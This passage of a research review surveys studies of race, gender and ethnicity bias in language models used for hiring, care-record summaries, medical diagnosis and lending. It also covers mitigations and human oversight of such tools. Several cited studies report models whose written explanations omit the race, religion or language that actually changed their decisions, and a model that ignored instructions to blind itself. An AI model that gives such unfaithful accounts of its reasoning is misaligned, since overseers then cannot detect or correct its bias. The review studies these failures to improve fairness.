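A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the model assigned only wedding words to Julia and only office words to Ben. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

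The researchers also had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. It also tended to choose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. Across the eight models, the choices followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, though less strongly than the word associations did.

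To link biased associations to biased decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the odds of a choice that disadvantaged the stereotyped group were about 2.7 times as high with a complete association as with none. If the odds were even with no association, the probability of such a choice would rise from 50% to 73%.

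This shows that associations and choices go together, but GPT-4 made each choice right after sorting the words. It may have been staying consistent with its earlier answer, as chatbots often do within a conversation. The choices also resembled the word test, because GPT-4 had to assign each person one of two contrasting roles, and the profiles, which it had written itself, gave it little other information to use.

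When the researchers described one person and asked for a yes or no answer, GPT-4 was less biased. It agreed that female students should study science 91% of the time, and that they should study the humanities 100% of the time. Among the eight models, the larger ones had stronger associations but didn't make more biased decisions, which also weakens the link between associations and decisions.

GPT-4's preference for white executives and the results of the 2026 hiring audits, in which most models treated Black applicants as well as white ones or better, can both be true because they concern different decisions. In the audits, models decided whether to interview or choose someone for a given job, as an employer's screening tool does. Bai and colleagues asked which job suited whom, which is the kind of decision a careers chatbot makes. A model could approve a Black applicant for every post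 and still suggest lower-status posts when the applicant asks where to apply.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to medicine with ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger associations again predicted more stereotyped choices. However, some of the choices were descriptions of patients, which affect care only if someone acts on them. In one prompt, the models had to choose which of two patients, one white and one Black, was more likely to be described as "adherent" and which as "resistant".

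### Removing a stereotype from a model

A better test of cause and effect is to remove a stereotype and see whether the decisions change. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with three small open models. They asked questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". On average, Llama 3.1 8B gave the stereotyped answers 78% of the probability and the alternatives 22%. They then retrained each model until the two answers were about equally probable, while penalising changes to its behaviour on neutral questions.

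They then used the original and retrained models to predict whether people had a job, earned more than $50,000 a year or were a good credit risk. They first trained each model on examples of the task. The table shows the percentage-point gap between women and men in how often they got the favourable prediction, before and after the researchers removed the stereotype.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
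|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 → 6 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61 → 9 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 42 → 3 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across three measures, and Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that removing stereotypes makes later decisions fairer. They are probably right about the direction, but the effect was small. They also tried a version in which a simple statistical program made the predictions from the language model's internal numbers. In their published figures for both versions, averaged over all models and datasets, removing about nine tenths of the measured stereotype reduced the gap in favourable predictions from 15.3 to 14.5 points, or by about a twentieth.

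The credit results changed more, but inconsistently. The gap halved for Phi-3 Mini and more than doubled for Llama. The credit dataset is small, so chance may explain some of these changes.

The effect was probably small because the models could also learn about men and women from the income data, which records each person's sex and in which more men than women earn over $50,000. A model that learns to predict those records accurately will favour men whether or not it starts with a stereotype about loans. Stereotypes might matter more in a tool that gets only a prompt, with no past decisions to learn from, but the study didn't test one.

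### Summaries of patients and care records

A language model's descriptions can affect decisions in public services even when a person makes the decision. In Britain and the United States, care workers use language models to summarise long case records, and a busy care manager may read only the summary.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries using real records from a London local authority, in which social workers described the needs of 617 older people, 361 of them women. Rickman used Llama 3 to write a second version of each record with the sex changed, leaving out records that wouldn't make sense after the swap, such as ones mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

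Summaries by Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women in any theme or word, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It called someone "disabled" 19 times, and 18 of those times it was describing a man.

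Individual pairs of summaries show why this could matter. Gemma described one man as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. For a woman with the same record, it wrote that she was independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary included delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's had "health complications". Rickman checked whether the models were inventing diagnoses for men and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma was mostly omitting details about women.

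Software that rates how positive a text is gave higher scores to Gemma's summaries about women than to those about men. But councils allocate care by need, so a woman whose summary calls her independent may wait longer for help than a man whose summary calls him disabled. An auditor who looked only for insulting language would have wrongly concluded that the bias harmed men.

Rickman didn't measure whether any care manager would have acted differently, and an in-person assessment might correct a misleading summary. The harm is plausible because care managers use the missing facts. A model that left out only a woman's hobbies would be less worrying, even if its word counts differed just as much.

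Another medical study, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, measured both how models portray patients and how they diagnose them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each generated 15,000 fictional patients across 15 heart and circulatory conditions. Compared with US health data, GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions. The researchers then took notes from 50 real patients, changed the patients' sex and asked GPT-4o for diagnoses. Its accuracy differed significantly between men and women.

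The two biases appeared together, but one didn't necessarily cause the other. Both could come from medical writing that treats a man as the typical heart patient. If so, telling the model to invent more female patients would fix the portrayal without changing the diagnoses.

### Salaries and recommendations for the same résumés

Keita and colleagues measured descriptions and decisions for the same job candidates, and varied the name separately from the words describing the person. They started with 2,484 anonymous résumés from 24 fields, such as teaching and engineering. They gave each résumé twelve identities, a man and a woman from each of six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white), and kept the work history, education and skills the same.

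Each identity included pronouns, a name with a title such as Mr. or Mrs., and a line about affiliations and sometimes languages. The researchers also added stereotyped descriptions. A woman might be described as "understanding" and a "people manager", and the man with the same record as "technical" and a "technical lead".

Five models processed every version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In separate requests, they estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, so newer models may behave differently.

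Every model gave the man's version a higher average salary estimate in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715. This was also true within each of the six groups. Differences between the groups varied much more from model to model. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, and Llama showed none.

The researchers counted the adjectives in the recommendations that suggest warmth, such as friendliness and honesty, or agency, meaning assertiveness. Women's recommendations had a larger share of warm adjectives in every case, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points. The share of assertive adjectives was 0.33 to 2.09 points higher in men's recommendations. The first job suggested was also managerial slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 points.

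The models' warm descriptions of women may have repeated the wording of the résumés, because the researchers had put warm words into the women's résumés and assertive ones into the men's. The lower pay for women therefore may not have come from a stereotype of women as warm. To check, the researchers took 300 résumés with Black and white names and tested all four combinations of a man's or woman's identity with masculine or feminine wording. They used four of the models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5.

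The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate. "Identity" means switching from a woman's name, title and pronouns to a man's, and "wording" means switching from the feminine descriptions to the masculine ones. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model and role | Identity | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
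| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19%* | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45%* | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47%* | +2.85% | +3.32% |

The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. The man's identity clearly raised it in four of them, where it accounted for 32% to 59% of the total increase. In six of the eight, a woman with the masculine wording got a higher average estimate than a man with the feminine wording.

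Some of the wording effect may have been reasonable. "Technical lead" and "people manager" could describe different jobs, and some of the masculine phrases mentioned senior posts, such as chairing a board committee. An employer might fairly pay more for those. The researchers also had a language model write the phrases and didn't check how masculine or feminine people found them. The experiment shows that the inserted descriptions change salary estimates, but not how much of that change came from impressions of character.

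The recommendations depended almost entirely on the wording. Switching the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect on warmth or agency in only one of 16 comparisons, and in that one the man's identity made the recommendation less assertive. For the full set of résumés, the researchers removed the inserted words from both recommendations in each pair and compared what was left. For the recruiter role, the gap in warmth fell from 1.03–2.28 points to 0–1.26, and the gap in agency fell to about half a point or less. The main exception was DeepSeek, where about 70% of the gap in warmth remained.

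When the wording was the same, DeepSeek and Llama, in the recruiter role, therefore estimated higher salaries for men without describing men and women in detectably different terms. An auditor who read only the recommendations would have missed the salary gap. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough to hide a small difference in the descriptions, but the models wrote the recommendations in separate requests, so those texts couldn't have influenced the salary estimates.

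### When a trait attribution changes an outcome

A description can influence a decision only if it reaches the person or system that decides. Suppose a model summarises the engineer's résumé as the work of a "supportive colleague" and leaves out that she led a design team. If a second model scores only the summary, she may lose points, much as Keita and colleagues' candidates lost salary when their résumés had the feminine wording. If the second model is given only the full résumé, the summary won't change her score, but it may still influence a recruiter who reads it later.

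The trait also has to matter for the decision, and the same trait can help or hurt the person described. Describing someone as frail might get them more home care but lose them a job. A doctor who reads that a patient is anxious might offer treatment for anxiety, or might take the patient's chest pain less seriously.

A stereotype probably influences a decision more when there is little other evidence. GPT-4 had only its own short profiles when it chose between Julia and Ben. In Wang and colleagues' hiring audit, the disability penalty was largest for candidates with no work experience. Detailed, relevant information about a person may reduce reliance on assumptions, though it didn't prevent the salary gaps in Keita and colleagues' study.

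Finally, the effect has to be large enough to move someone across a cut-off. A tool might score applicants out of 100, with emotional stability worth 10 of those points. If a model rates women's emotional stability 0.4 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, each woman's total score drops by about one point. With a pass mark of 80, that drop would fail a woman who would have scored 80.5 but not one who would have scored 85.

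To test this properly, an auditor would change only the trait rating in an application, then apply the employer's own selection rule and see who makes the shortlist. None of these studies did that with a personality rating like those in the HEXACO audit.

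## Do hidden names, fairness instructions or changes to the model remove the bias?

If a hiring tool scores the same application differently under another name, the obvious remedy is to delete the name. Public employers already redact names, gender and nationality for human recruiters. An employer can also tell the model to be fair, make it explain its decisions or switch to another model. Anyone with the model's weights can also change how it works.

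### Hiding names

Deleting a name removes the effect of the name itself, but it leaves the rest of the résumé, including the engineer's two-year gap. Keita and colleagues found that gendered wording changed salary estimates even when the name stayed the same.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés without names, written for 100 real job adverts in Singapore. They made versions of each résumé by adding a short section that listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The entries suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Malay and baking. This gave 4,000 variants, plus 100 résumés without the section.

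The models could usually tell which group a variant suggested. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, scoring about 0.97 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The languages contained no information about gender, but adding activities, volunteering and hobbies raised the gender score from 0.47 to 0.98.

The additions also changed outcomes. When the models compared each variant with the résumé without the added section, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. When they scored résumés one at a time, the groups differed by 6.3 points in how often they got the top score for a job. Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did best, and Malay and Indian applicants worst. In the one-at-a-time scoring, men also ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of what most audits with names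 have found.

Some of this may be reasonable, since belonging to a robotics club is some evidence, though weak, of technical skill. But the groups ranked in a similar order for jobs dominated by men, jobs dominated by women and neutral jobs. When the résumés differed only in the language listed, all four models that Tan and colleagues tested this way chose the Chinese version most often, although none of the adverts asked for a language. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so ordinary résumés may reveal less about a candidate's group.

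An employer could also delete languages from résumés. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether that would be enough to hide ethnicity, using 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that listed only English. Sentences about community work and interests suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine open-weight models had to name the group or answer that they couldn't tell. Overall, they named the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time when the clues were faint, depending on the model.

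Education can also reveal race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college also suggests prestige and region, so race may not be the only reason for the preference.

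### Guessing a group and using the guess

A model that can infer an applicant's group doesn't necessarily use that information. Chen and Xiao had their models score the same résumés for suitability and estimated that any common difference between the scores of minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

That is reassuring about average scores, but less so about applicants near a cut-off. Every invented applicant met all the mandatory requirements and most of the desirable ones. Most of the models shortlisted everyone, so a small bias had little chance of keeping anyone off the shortlist.

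Chen and Xiao also show that an audit can easily overstate bias. When they made the models choose between résumés without allowing ties, the ratio of selection rates in one comparison with Anglo applicants was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

Tan and colleagues did allow ties and still found differences. The two studies used different models, countries and clues, so it isn't clear why they disagree. Perhaps the models reacted mainly to languages, which Chen and Xiao kept the same.

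An employer that hides names therefore needs to check whether a model can still infer an applicant's group and whether changing the remaining clues changes the decision. The second check matters more, because a model might mark applicants down for a hobby that is common in one group without associating the hobby with that group.

### Telling the model to be fair

Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this was also true under more realistic conditions. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity. One, taken from an earlier study, explicitly prohibited both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

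When models were given fairness instructions and little information about the employer, the race and gender gaps in their decisions to interview IT workers were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same fairness instructions, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

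In the open model Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points once the prompt described Meta. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained after they deleted it from the prompt.

The bare test may also have made the fairness instructions look more effective than they were. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in that test, but between 40% and 83% when given realistic details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups, so the bare test may have hidden some of the bias. Either way, it was a poor guide to how the models would behave in use.

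The realistic test still gave almost no description of the job, which is an important omission. It also used models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the newer studies discussed here repeated it on models released in 2026.

Asking a model to imagine that it doesn't know someone's race can be worse than saying nothing. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the text left out race and gender, using the log odds of a yes:

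log(P(yes) / P(no))

For GPT-4.1, mentioning race and gender shifted this figure by 3.85 on average. The shift was 4.64 when the prompt said to ignore them, and 9.24 when it asked what the model would have decided without knowing them. The instructions reduced some average gaps between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave when race and gender weren't mentioned. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 went from favouring men to favouring women.

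These shifts don't always change a decision. A shift of 3.85 raises a 50% chance of a yes to 98%, but the same shift in the other direction lowers a 99.99% chance only to 99.5%.

Giving the model a fair-minded role didn't reliably help either. Keita and colleagues prompted models to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training who used standard pay frameworks. The salary gap between men and women was slightly smaller with the expert role in three models and larger in two. In Llama, it grew from 2.2% to 2.8%.

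### Asking for reasons

Tan and colleagues found that asking models to explain each decision before making it did not reliably reduce bias. When the models first wrote two or three sentences of explanation, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in separate scores. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant pattern, so the study doesn't show that explanations increase bias.

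A model's explanations are also a poor way to detect bias, because each can look sensible until it is compared with another. Karvonen and Marks gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model recommended interviewing Williams and described her military background as a sign of discipline and reliability. It rejected Baker, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

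One such pair could occur by chance, but in that test the model selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the name for 63 résumés, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly for hidden factors in hiring, lending and university admissions. In one lending test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. Its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. Models did cite many other factors, so their explanations have some value, but an explanation that doesn't mention race or religion is weak evidence that neither affected the decision.

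### Editing the model while it runs

As an alternative to instructions, Karvonen and Marks changed the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it reads a résumé. They ran short invented scenarios about people of different races through the model and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction that encodes race, and they found a direction for gender in the same way.

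They then set the position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the model's list of numbers, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v · u is the text's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Suppose texts about Black people average 6 on the race direction and texts about white people average 2. Then b is 4, and the edit sets every text's position to 4 and leaves the rest of v unchanged. It does this at every layer and token.

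The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced the bias from college names, even though the researchers found the race direction without using any college names. Redaction can reduce that bias only if someone thinks to remove the college.

To see whether the edit damaged the models, the researchers gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also recorded how many candidates each model accepted in the realistic tests.

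| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Candidates accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The exam scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The changes in acceptance rates may matter more to an employer, because the edited Gemma 3 12B would send a quarter more people to interview. Removing bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main cause of these changes, can't easily explain a 13.5-point rise in acceptance. Closing a 12-point gap by accepting more of the disadvantaged half of the candidates raises the overall rate by only 6 points, and closing such gaps for both race and gender raises it by 12. The edit probably also changed how readily the model accepts candidates in general, so an employer would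 have to reset its cut-off.

The study covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. Earlier edits of this kind removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed, so the method needs testing on each new model. A more recent approach, *Fairness Pruning*, looks for individual neurons that react to demographic details, but its tests cover only models with up to 3 billion weights. (Arzaghi and colleagues made a more lasting change by retraining models to drop a stereotype.)

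All of these edits require the model's weights. A vendor that runs an open-weight model can make them, but an employer that rents access to GPT or Claude can't.

### Switching to a model that looks neutral

An employer might instead choose whichever model shows the smallest gaps, but that could be a model that barely distinguishes between applicants.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* found this problem in free chatbots in 2025. For a human resources job, ChatGPT's fast version scored a suitable HR manager 83 out of 100, a bank call centre manager 61 and a finance manager 24. Grok's fast version gave them 92, 92 and 89. Another test used a waiter's résumé stuffed with financial jargon, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. For a finance director job, Grok's fast version and the slow version of Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, rated it far above an ordinary waiter's résumé.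 The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both very low scores. The study used only a few résumés, but a model that gives high scores for keywords isn't fit to screen anyone, even if names don't affect its scores.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built a more thorough test from 186 job descriptions. For each job, they wrote a résumé that met the requirements, then made stronger and weaker versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different races or genders. A good screener should pick the stronger candidate when qualifications differ and call a tie when they are equal.

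The table shows results for seven of their nine models on real, anonymised résumés for software engineers.

| Model | Picked the stronger candidate | Called a tie between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 82% |

Llama 3.3 70B called a tie in 57% of the pairs where one candidate was better. An auditor who tested only equal candidates would miss this, and the model would look like one of the fairest. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at finding the stronger candidate, but it more often picked a winner when the candidates were equal.

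### What a deployer can do from outside

An employer without access to the weights can still control what the model receives. Before the first request, the employer's software should remove names, pronouns, titles and email addresses, along with languages, colleges and hobbies irrelevant to the job. It should also start a new session for each applicant. Christian and Mazor found that when the original case was still in the conversation, rewriting it without race and gender didn't make the model answer as if it had never received those details. Sending only the redacted text to a new copy of the model did, at least for the details removed.

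Removing demographic details from a prompt shouldn't be left to the model. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender and let it consult a blind copy of itself, it did so in only 24% of cases. A third of the requests it sent to the copy still contained gendered pronouns.

Redaction can remove useful information, because some clues to an applicant's demographic group are also qualifications. Volunteering may show that someone can lead a team, and a clinic may need a receptionist who speaks Spanish. If the employer keeps such details, it should change them in test applications for jobs where they are irrelevant and see whether the decisions change.

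Fairness instructions are easy to add, but the employer should test them in the full prompt it will use, including its own company description and cut-off. Castleman and colleagues' method works with an employer's own job adverts, so the employer can also check, in the same exercise, whether the tool identifies better candidates. The employer should repeat both tests after every model update, because Gao and colleagues found that even the direction of bias can differ between model versions from the same developer.

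These tests cover only the factors that someone thinks to check. Arcuschin and colleagues' method helps find others, and it needs only the model's answers. A second language model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might affect decisions. Software then adds or removes each detail and records whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the detail. In hiring, QwQ-32B accepted applicants 4 percentage points more often when they could speak Spanish, usually without giving that as a reason. The employer still has to judge whether Spanish is relevant to the job.

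## What happens between the model's output and the final decision?

A biased score harms the engineer only if it affects what the employer does. A recruiter might follow the tool's advice, overrule it, or never find out that she applied. An auditor who tests only the tool can't tell which of these will happen.

Employers with many applicants rarely read every application. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a vendor whose clients received an average of 2,404 applications per position. The vendor's software recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position. The researchers couldn't observe what employers did next, but they think it very likely that employers rejected the applicants it didn't recommend without anyone considering them. Recruiters with fewer applications look further down the list. The paper cites a study in which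 applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

### Following biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased tool. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés, then chose three men to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. Other people had rated these four men's work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants who didn't choose him had to pick two men from one racial group and one from the other.

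The researchers invented the tool's recommendations to control the bias. Moderately biased recommendations copied or reversed the preferences of three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested. Severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

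The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates, and how often participants did.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: advice | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
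| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices matched it so closely that any differences could be due to chance. They resisted severely biased advice slightly, but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how often a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with the tool. They might have objected if the tool had passed over someone clearly better. Each participant also made only four decisions, one of them with severely biased advice, and nobody can recognise a pattern of bias from one list. A recruiter who uses a tool for months has more chance of noticing a pattern.

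Participants made somewhat less stereotyped choices if they first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people associate, for example, white faces with high status. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs, but no single comparison was statistically significant. The 13% is an average across every kind of advice, including no advice, so it doesn't show that the test helps people resist a biased tool in particular.

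Scepticism about the tool helped only when its bias matched familiar stereotypes. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by about 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. This matters because the 2026 hiring audits mostly found models favouring women and Black applicants, which recruiters may not expect.

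### Professionals who knew about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

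Some professionals decided without advice, some had advice from a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" tool that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. These users followed its advice as often as others followed the fair tool's.

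The payments may partly explain this, since a professional who thought gender predicted performance had a financial reason to use it. Real employers have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views on fairness.

The fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italians, and they could overrule the tool to get the applicant they wanted. Letting people overrule a tool can therefore introduce bias as well as remove it.

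### The case against relying on human oversight

Many policies allow algorithms in important decisions if a person oversees them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that people can't do the checking the policies expect, and that the promise of checking makes flawed tools seem safe to use.

The first claim draws partly on experiments that Green and Yiling Chen published from 2019 to 2021. They studied risk scores, such as a prediction of whether a defendant will be arrested again. The scores could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were bad at judging when a score was wrong, and when they departed from it, they were usually mistaken. People also used the scores in racially biased ways. Explaining the predictions didn't help. In later experiments, people who saw a risk score gave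 risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without realising it.

Studies outside the laboratory have found that people trust automated systems both too much and too little. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

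One reason for these failures is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Another is that organisations often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Demographic bias is particularly hard to find this way because a recruiter who reads one application at a time can't see that the tool would have scored it 2 points higher under another name.

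Green's second claim concerns what happens when a court or government assumes that oversight works. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that changing them raises the concerns that made the court insist on discretion. Green argues that if the court doubted that COMPAS was accurate or fair, it should have barred judges from using the score until COMPAS improved. Green also worries that the person overseeing the system will take the blame when it fails.

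Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. In hiring, this would mean testing recruiters and the tool together.

Green's evidence all predates current language models, and much of it comes from courts and policing. In one counterexample from Green's review, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their screening tool's errors.

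### Recruiters who improved the result

The best evidence that human review can reduce bias in hiring comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, a model has scored how well each CV matches the job advert and first shown the recruiters 100 candidates, whom they can consider or skip. The recruiters don't see names, photos or gender.

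Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the selection rate for available women by the rate for available men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The tool alone, using its top candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the tool's list | 0.81 |
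| Recruiters who considered the list, then searched | 0.85 |
| – their choices from the tool's list | 0.79 |
| – their choices from their own searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who considered the tool's list chose a more balanced group from it than they would have by following its ranking, and an even more balanced group when they searched for themselves. In these jobs, the ratio also rose with the attention candidates received, from 0.73 for those who appeared on the recruiter's screen to 0.78 for those whose CVs the recruiter opened and 0.85 for those the recruiter contacted.

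It is less certain that using the tool made recruiters fairer than working without it. Recruiters chose when to use it, often according to how difficult a job seemed. The tool's list was slightly more balanced for the jobs where they used it (0.71), so some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the jobs rather than the tool. The ratios also don't account for qualifications, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired.

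Still, unlike Wilson's participants, these recruiters corrected much of the tool's imbalance. They could search the whole database and find people the tool had left out. They also made the final decision on whom to contact, and viewed about 106 CVs per job on average. This is very different from what Zhao and Wei call decorative approval. However, the recruiter study and Wilson's differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most.

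Other changes may help. Green accepts that people can make better use of advice if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a way to start, using the example of software that scores recorded interviews. The employer first writes down what could go wrong, in this case that the software underrates some applicants. A recruiter looking for that mistake would need to watch some of the low-scoring interviews.

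Improving an AI tool can make the people using it less careful, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

### When many employers use one tool

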